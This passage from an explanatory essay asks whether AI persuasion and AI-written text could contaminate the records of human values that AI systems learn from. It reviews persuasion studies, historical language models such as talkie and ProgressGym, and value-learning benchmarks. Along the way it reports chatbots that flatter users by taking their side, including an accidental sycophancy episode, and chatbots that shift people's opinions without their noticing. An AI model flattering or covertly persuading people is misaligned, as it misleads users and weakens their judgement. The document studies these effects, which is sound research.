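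Unlike a soap opera, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which British adults had short conversations with a model instructed to change their minds on a political issue. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a single message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

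Few researchers have followed people for longer than that. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, participants talked to one of four chatbots about immigration or the minimum wage for up to 500 seconds and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up. It recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after a single conversation, in most cases close to ten.

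| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Margin of error of the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Expert humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 85% of the AI's effect had gone. If it had kept fading as fast as GPT-4o's did in the first month, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months. The comparison is loose because the experiments and models were different, but it suggests that the fading slows and that a little of the change lasts.

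The remaining 1.9 points is a small shift for one person but not for a population's average. If opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, it is about 0.08 standard deviations, as much as acceptance of homosexuality rises in two years. In the survey example at the start, a shift of 0.07 was enough to make a fifteen-year-old record of a slowly drifting trait more accurate than a survey taken today. A population's average would move that far only if chatbots pushed everybody the same way. Campaigns that push in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

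Fading also matters less if the conversations continue. Suppose each one moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives a month. For someone who has one such conversation every month, the shift will eventually range from about 7 points just before each conversation to about 17 just after. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. But an influence that fades within weeks can still keep a population's answers away from where they would otherwise be if it is repeated often enough, as Boothroyd and colleagues suspect constant television does.

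AI can also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on actions such as signing a petition. Giving money may be harder to influence for long. When professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to donate, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. An opinion on the minimum wage is mostly about how to achieve a goal. If a chatbot convinces someone that a higher minimum wage would eliminate jobs, it has changed a belief, but the person may care about poor workers as much as before. Most of the persuasion experiments therefore provide little evidence about the traits the defender has in mind.

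### Moral advice, flattery and company

Some experiments come closer to those traits. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and his colleagues gave people advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them to judge a trolley problem. People's judgments tended to follow the advice they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most thought they would have given the same answer without the advice.

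People's failure to notice the influence matters for whether the change was legitimate. Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because people cannot understand why they have the resulting preference. Warnings may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that some participants saw before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. In one study, others also learned what the chatbot was trying to achieve. As the title indicates, the intervention gave some protection. But a warning can hardly help against an influence that nobody knows about, including the developer.

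In 2025 Myra Cheng and her colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those whose chatbot took their side became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the flattering answers as better. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would make it more flattering, much as OpenAI accidentally did in April 2025. The researchers measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, so nobody knows whether a year of flattery makes a person less inclined to apologise in general.

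Companionship is the clearest case of AI engaging an old emotion. Kanwal and Tran point to users who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and romantic partners. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed almost a thousand chatbot users and found that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. This may be because people who are already lonely use chatbots more. The trial also fits the idea that the need for company stays the same while people find a new way to satisfy it.

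None of these experiments tested whether AI changes how strongly people fear danger, love their children or dislike hurting someone. A person who follows a chatbot's advice about the footbridge might still feel sick at the thought of pushing a man off it. To find out, researchers would have to compare people before and after months of chatbot use, measuring something like the blood-vessel reactions that Cushman and colleagues recorded during pretend violence.

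### When only the record has changed

Survey answers and web text can shift even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose AI has written a share q of the texts in a collection, and these differ by an average of a from what people would have written themselves. The collection's average then moves by

shift = q × a.

If q is 0.24, as in the earlier estimate for web pages, and the AI text differs from people's own views by 0.4 standard deviations, the shift is about 0.1 standard deviations. The real figure may be lower, since AI edited some of those pages rather than writing them. Still, a shift of 0.1 would be slightly larger than the effect that remained ten months after a persuasive conversation, and nobody could tell the two apart from the averages.

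A record can also change along with the person. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. The posts are a changed record, while the survey answers suggest that the writers' opinions, or at least the opinions they were willing to state, had changed too. Borrowing chatbot words such as "delve" is weaker evidence of changed values, because people can pick up a word without changing what they value.

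Researchers could separate these effects by measuring the same people in several ways. For example, suppose AI has shifted typed answers to a moral question by 0.20 standard deviations and in-person answers by 0.12, and the in-person shift falls to 0.03 after two months without AI. Then 0.08 of the shift appeared only in typed answers, and 0.09 was a change in expression that lasted only while people kept using AI. At most 0.03 could be a change in disposition, and even that might be only a remembered argument. People answer differently in person even without AI, so the researchers would also need to compare typed and in-person answers from before AI. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

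By that standard, the television studies are evidence of a change in how a disposition is expressed. A taste that shifts after fifteen minutes of looking at photographs, and may shift back within a week, does not amount to a changed instinct. But the studies could not have detected a slow change in the disposition itself, because they measured only which bodies people liked, what they told interviewers and how many children they had.

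### Does the disposition underneath stay the same?

A defender of stable traits can reply that television changed only what people's inherited dispositions respond to. In one version of this reply, humans may have inherited a tendency to prefer heavier partners when food is scarce and slimmer ones when it is plentiful, because where people often go hungry, body fat is a sign that a woman can survive a bad season. On this account, villagers with television preferred thinner women because those villagers were also better fed.

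In *Nutritional status and the influence of TV consumption*, Jucker, Thornborrow and colleagues (2017) tested this with 112 people in three of the same Nicaraguan villages.

| Village | Television in the village | Food supply | Average viewing, hours a week | Average preferred BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Better | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| B | Yes | Poorer | 12.2 | 27.0 |
| C | No | Poorer | 3.6 | 29.2 |

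Villages B and C had similarly poor food supplies, but people in B preferred a BMI about two points lower, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. When the researchers modelled individual preferences, television viewing was a likely influence, with a probability of 90% to over 95% depending on what else the model included. They found no likely link with hunger, diet or food insecurity. This is evidence against the food theory but does not rule it out, because villages A and B watched similar amounts of television, yet their preferences differed almost as much as those of B and C, and A was better fed and wealthier. Boothroyd and colleagues also suspect that television is pushing ideals below the healthiest weight for people who face recurrent hunger, which is the opposite of what an adaptation to scarcity should do.

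A better argument for the defender is that the stable trait is how people learn what to like. Newcastle University (2019) quotes Boothroyd as saying, "If there's something that's universal about attraction, it is how flexible it is." Boothroyd and colleagues describe two general kinds of learning that could explain their results. People come to like the sort of body they see most often, and they come to like features they have seen together with wealth or status, which television often pairs with thinness. Both tendencies could be universal, and neither need have changed when the electricity arrived.

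This saves the claim that the disposition is stable, but the disposition doesn't protect people's wants from AI, as the defender needed it to. If people inherit a tendency to like whatever they see most, then what they like depends on who supplies the pictures. For the last few decades that has often been a television network. Increasingly it is an AI system that recommends or generates images, so the tendency gives AI a way to change what people want.

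An AI system that learns values has a further problem, because it has data only on expressions. If it were trained only on preferences from village C, two accounts would fit the data equally well: that people like women with a BMI of about 29, and that people like the kind of women they see around them. The accounts would make the same predictions until television arrived, when the first would fail. Data from all the villages would help the system choose between them, because television viewing varied from village to village. Franklin and colleagues cite a related proof that nobody can use behaviour alone to infer both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, without adding assumptions about what they ought to want. Similarly, we cannot tell from behaviour in a single environment how much of it comes from the disposition and how much from the surroundings.

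The defender may still be right about fear, parental love or the horror of violence, which could respond less to pictures and arguments than body ideals do. This evidence doesn't show that AI has altered any of them, but it can't rule out that AI could, because no study has lasted long enough to measure decades of AI influence. The longest follow-up checked for effects of a single conversation less than a year later. The Brazilian researchers could study two decades of television because Globo took that long to cover the country, so they could compare areas that had its signal with areas that didn't. Chatbots have spread much faster, and researchers measuring their effect in 2045 will struggle to find people chatbots haven't reached, directly or through friends.

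## What an AI system could learn from the stable part alone

Even if AI leaves fear, parental love and the horror of violence unchanged, and old records describe these traits accurately, the records may settle few of the choices an AI system has to make.

### What shared dispositions leave undecided

A hypothetical town has to choose a policy after a run of violent crimes. It can impose a curfew or leave the streets open and accept more crime. Nearly everyone dislikes being controlled and fears being attacked, so this example treats both dispositions as universal. The table gives invented scores out of ten for the two policies and, for comparison, a massacre of the townspeople.

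| Outcome | Liberty | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open streets | 8 | 4 |
| Curfew | 3 | 8 |
| Massacre | 0 | 0 |

If a person gives liberty a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the value of an outcome to that person is

w × liberty + (1 − w) × safety.

The massacre ranks last whatever the weight w is, but open streets rank above the curfew only if w is above 4/9 (about 0.44). So a woman with a weight of 0.5 and her neighbour with a weight of 0.4 want opposite policies even though they share both concerns. Their shared concerns only partly determine how they rank the three outcomes.

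The number of unsettled choices grows quickly as options are added. With nine unranked policies and one massacre, there are 45 pairs to choose between. The shared dispositions settle only the nine pairs that include the massacre. A government or an AI assistant spends nearly all its time on choices like the other 36.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes the same point about utility functions, which give every outcome a number. A great many of them fit people's evolved moral intuitions. Some clearly don't, such as the utility function of an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and others fit so awkwardly that only some people could accept them.

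Ruling out the paperclip maker matters because a system that reliably avoided what nearly everyone regards as a catastrophe would be much safer than one that didn't. But real policies seldom make a catastrophe certain. Suppose the curfew would cut the yearly chance of a massacre from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. An AI system that knows only that everyone ranks a massacre last can't tell whether that reduction is worth a curfew, because that depends on how much worse a massacre is than a curfew. The ranking, like other moral rules, also doesn't always cover everyone, since people have celebrated the destruction of an enemy's town.

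### Stable wants that people reject

Many people would rather not act on some of the most stable traits, such as favouring one's own group. A manager may notice that he warms to applicants from his home town and ask a colleague to remove names and addresses from the applications. An AI system that learned only from his past hiring would learn the favouritism, but his request shows that he doesn't want favouritism to decide who gets the job. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a want about one's own wants a second-order desire.

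Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss the broader doubt that learning a value evolved may undermine the justification for holding it, because natural selection favoured values that helped people reproduce, whether or not those values were right. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system trained to discard favouritism on these grounds might also discard people's special concern for friends and family.

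Old records contain second-order desires, for example in the diary of a man ashamed of his temper. But people's views on which inclinations to resist change over time. Many of the Americans who supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972 presumably saw no reason to resist that preference. A clean record can therefore show that people favour their own group. But an AI system needs recent evidence, which AI may have influenced, to find out whether people today want help acting on that tendency or overcoming it.

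### Nine centuries of language models

The closest thing to a practical test is a historical language model, which developers train on text from before a chosen date so that it reflects the language and views of that time. Such a model can learn values without anyone labelling them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains that authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable, so a model that learns to predict their text also learns something about what was acceptable.

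In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained historical language models for every century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal texts and speeches. They wanted to help AI systems keep up with moral progress, not to find a fixed human nature. They wrote 5,104 questions and reduced each model's answers to 19 scores. Some scores covered worldview, such as whether the answers described the universe as God's creation or as a machine. Others covered the five "moral foundations" of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

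The worldview scores were generally less alike the further apart the centuries were, but the moral-foundation scores remained similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been relatively stable throughout history, which would support the case for stable traits.

The models may instead agree because they all started from the same model. The team built each one by giving extra training to Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 and had already trained on modern text. The copies will agree wherever the extra training fails to change them. Qiu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they can't be sure how fully training on the old texts gave the models the values of that time. They later trained a second set of models to try to capture those values better.

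Ordinary modern models have plenty of moral content for the copies to share. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that detected the moral foundations in models' internal activity. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) drew moral judgements from models trained only to predict text. Training on these judgements worked at least as well as training on human judgements.

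Modern influence also came in through the preparation of the texts and questions. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, cleaned the old texts, with instructions to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. The team used GPT-4 to remove moral questions that depended on knowledge of a particular time, which may have removed some of the questions on which answers differed most between centuries. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king described what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval king's subject.

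The measure may have hidden some change too. Qiu and colleagues compared two centuries by the cosine similarity of their scores,

similarity = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²),

which is 1 when the scores are in identical proportions. Suppose one century scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and another scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Their priorities are nearly opposite, yet their similarity is 0.88. The worldview questions made models pick a favourite from four competing answers, whereas the foundation questions let them treat all five concerns as important. As with the surveys about partners, ratings may have looked steadier than choices would have.

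### Models that have read only old text

Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the problem with Llama 3. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, one of the largest such models, trained on English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has an earlier cutoff. There are also models in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a family of small Polish models, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a classical Chinese one.

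Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Later material that got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (Levine and colleagues) | English before 1931, 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | Facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | English from 1700 to 1913, 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion | Possibly some, despite filters for library stamps and editors' credits |
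| Wieszcz-XIX (Kocur) | Polish from 1800 to 1918, 6.7 billion tokens | Up to 349 million | Later translations and other works, 0.04% to 0.38% of the text |
| Lüshi-1840 (Liu) | Classical Chinese from before 1840, 1.28 billion characters | 983 million | At least four later books, modern editors' notes and modern punctuation |

Dating the text is difficult. Liu's first attempt dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method treated the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as a reference to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection effectively stopped at 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model correctly supplied the next one.

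After redating the books, Liu tested a new model on histories that narrate events year by year. The test measured how improbable each passage was under the model, relative to a modern model. This figure was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, whereas the ratio was about 1 for general-purpose modern models, so the cutoff had an effect. But none of Liu's tests on the model detected the later material that a search of the books had found. Evidently, a historical model can pass a test of its cutoff even when its training books contain later material.

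Leaks this small hardly matter for studying values. If 0.38% of the Polish text came from after 1918 and differed from the rest by one standard deviation, the average would move by less than 0.004 standard deviations. The leaks would matter much more for testing whether a model could have predicted the First World War.

The developers mainly tested how well their models write and keep to their cutoffs. They did not repeat ProgressGym's moral questions, though talkie is well suited to them. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text. If talkie and its twin gave the same weight to care and fairness but different answers about marriage and work, that would be far better evidence of stable morality than agreement between copies of Llama 3.

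### Equality in the abstract

For *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Britain and the United States, assigning 121 to talkie and the rest to GPT-5.5. Participants could question their model freely, and they tried to predict how it would complete sentences such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband could already support the household.

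People talking with talkie often asked about women, race, homosexuality and immigration. Many pressed it on its reasoning or pointed out that its answers endorsed equality in the abstract but did not treat particular groups as equals. Anthropologists' records show a similar pattern, in which societies share a rule but disagree about whom it protects. An AI system that learned fairness from talkie's sources would learn that people praise equality, but would misjudge what most people now think equality requires.

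The finding is only suggestive. One researcher read all the conversations and grouped them by topic, without a formal coding scheme. Participants were deliberately looking for outdated attitudes. Talkie is also much less capable than GPT-5.5 and struggles to stay coherent in long conversations, so some contradictions may come from the model's limitations rather than from the attitudes of 1930.

As a side effect of the experiment, after using talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. After using GPT-5.5, the drop was only from 5.54 to 5.39. Participants mostly said their own values hadn't changed. But the shift still matters for contamination because a historical model is an AI system. If many people used one, it could influence what they believe about the past and perhaps how they judge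 the present.

### How modern influence returns in later training

Some of talkie's abstract egalitarianism might come from its post-training rather than from 1930. Talkie needed post-training before it could hold a conversation, and there are no chat transcripts from the 1920s to train it on. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones judged better. Finally, they trained it on practice conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

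The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues concede that this kind of training inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After the training, a smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. Nobody has measured whether the training also changed talkie's moral views.

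Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. Every word of every answer in its conversational training had to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a modern model helped to choose which answers to keep. That model could bias the selection without adding any modern words, for example by rating a crude defence of empire as less useful than a recipe for soap.

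Kocur's work shows that modern models can be unreliable at identifying old attitudes. The Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their sources. One continued the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a passage about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness, a stock figure of hostile journalism at the time. Kocur then collected 301 passages that mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group, all generated from neutral openings, and had five modern models classify which were prejudiced. One labeled 6% as prejudiced and another 40%. A researcher who used either model to sort old records would introduce its judgments into evidence meant to be free of modern models' influence.

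### Who wrote the record

Even a perfect historical model would reflect only what people published and libraries kept. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving text over-represents literate people with connections to institutions and contains little everyday speech. A slaveholder was likely to leave far more writing than the people he enslaved. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and one institution digitised four fifths of Kocur's Polish text. Collecting more text of the same kind would not correct the imbalance.

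Bias in whose writing survives does less harm to evidence about universal traits than to evidence about anything else. If everyone fears death and loves their children, it hardly matters whose letters survive. But writers' social position affects how they weigh liberty against order and whom they think a rule protects, and shared dispositions don't settle either question.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether models can represent particular people in the past and not just "the Victorians". The test has 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works published in Bombay and Tokyo. One question is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, wrote in 1922 that Indians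 themselves had introduced it. An 1882 colonial government report had credited Macaulay.

For questions that call for a passage by a particular kind of writer, Underwood and colleagues checked whether a model gave a genuine passage a higher probability than several false ones. Talkie did so only 25% of the time, but its modern twin did so 14% of the time, so learning from old text clearly helped. When models had to write their own answers, modern commercial models did better than the historical ones, but none was fully convincing. Underwood and colleagues also caution that a model of people's texts may not be a model of their minds.

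### Underlying values or surface patterns

A system that learns from old records has to separate a lasting value from the form it took at the time. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can make this kind of distinction, between deep values, which people want to have on reflection, and shallow preferences, such as a liking for formal language.

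In a typical case, a model receives 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that promotes justice. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the styles are swapped. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style, so guessing would score 0.5.

Nine models averaged 0.30, so they followed the surface feature in about 70% of cases. More examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The average was highest for tradition (0.51), followed by universalism (0.42).

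The examples fit both explanations equally well, and a user might care more about formality, so these results don't show that the models made mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their test a worst case because values and styles are seldom so perfectly matched in life. They also tested only what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what models learn in training. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, date from 2024 and 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores may well be out of date.

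But old records can create a similar ambiguity. If nearly every text in a collection contains both praise of fairness and the assumption that married women belong at home, a learner can't tell from those texts which will last. Varied evidence helps. Suppose that in 4 of the 40 examples the user chose the harmless option even though it was informal. A preference for harmlessness would then explain all 40 choices, while a preference for formality would explain only 36. Records from many countries and centuries could supply such exceptions, much as the Nicaraguan villages did for tastes in bodies.

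When Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models the values involved in the benchmark's choices, the models matched values to choices with high accuracy. They seem to have more trouble working out the values than applying them. Developers might therefore do better to state the stable values outright than to rely on an AI system to extract them from old text.

### A starting assumption or a check

The stable values could be given to an AI system explicitly as a starting assumption, as Sarma and Hay propose for the emotions that humans share with other mammals. The system would assume that people care about both liberty and safety, and learn from recent evidence how they weigh one against the other. This would prevent some large errors, but AI influence could still contaminate the weights it learns. In the example of the town, suppose that residents give liberty a weight of 0.40 and that AI influence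 makes it look like 0.50. The system would then recommend open streets when the residents would have preferred a curfew. The starting assumption would not reveal the error, because both policies are consistent with it.

Developers could also use stable values to check what a system has learned from other sources. If its picture of human values implied that a massacre was acceptable, that picture would be badly wrong, whatever the recent data seemed to support. Unlike a starting assumption, a fixed check doesn't weaken as recent data accumulate.

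A subtler check would look for changes in opinions that have been stable. Opinion on killing in self-defence, for example, hardly changed in the countries with repeated surveys. If a new survey of the same population showed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would have good reason to suspect that AI had influenced the answers or that the survey itself had changed. Finding no shift would be less informative, because AI could change people's views on curfews without affecting their views on self-defence.

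Either use requires deciding which stable values to include. Favouring one's own group may be as old as caring for children, and a check that included it might flag a fair hiring process as wrong. Leaving it out is a moral judgement made by people today, whom AI may already have influenced. Developers would also have to exclude old opinions that only look permanent in an old collection of text. For example, a check based on everything talkie's sources have in common could flag it as wrong for a married woman to have a job.
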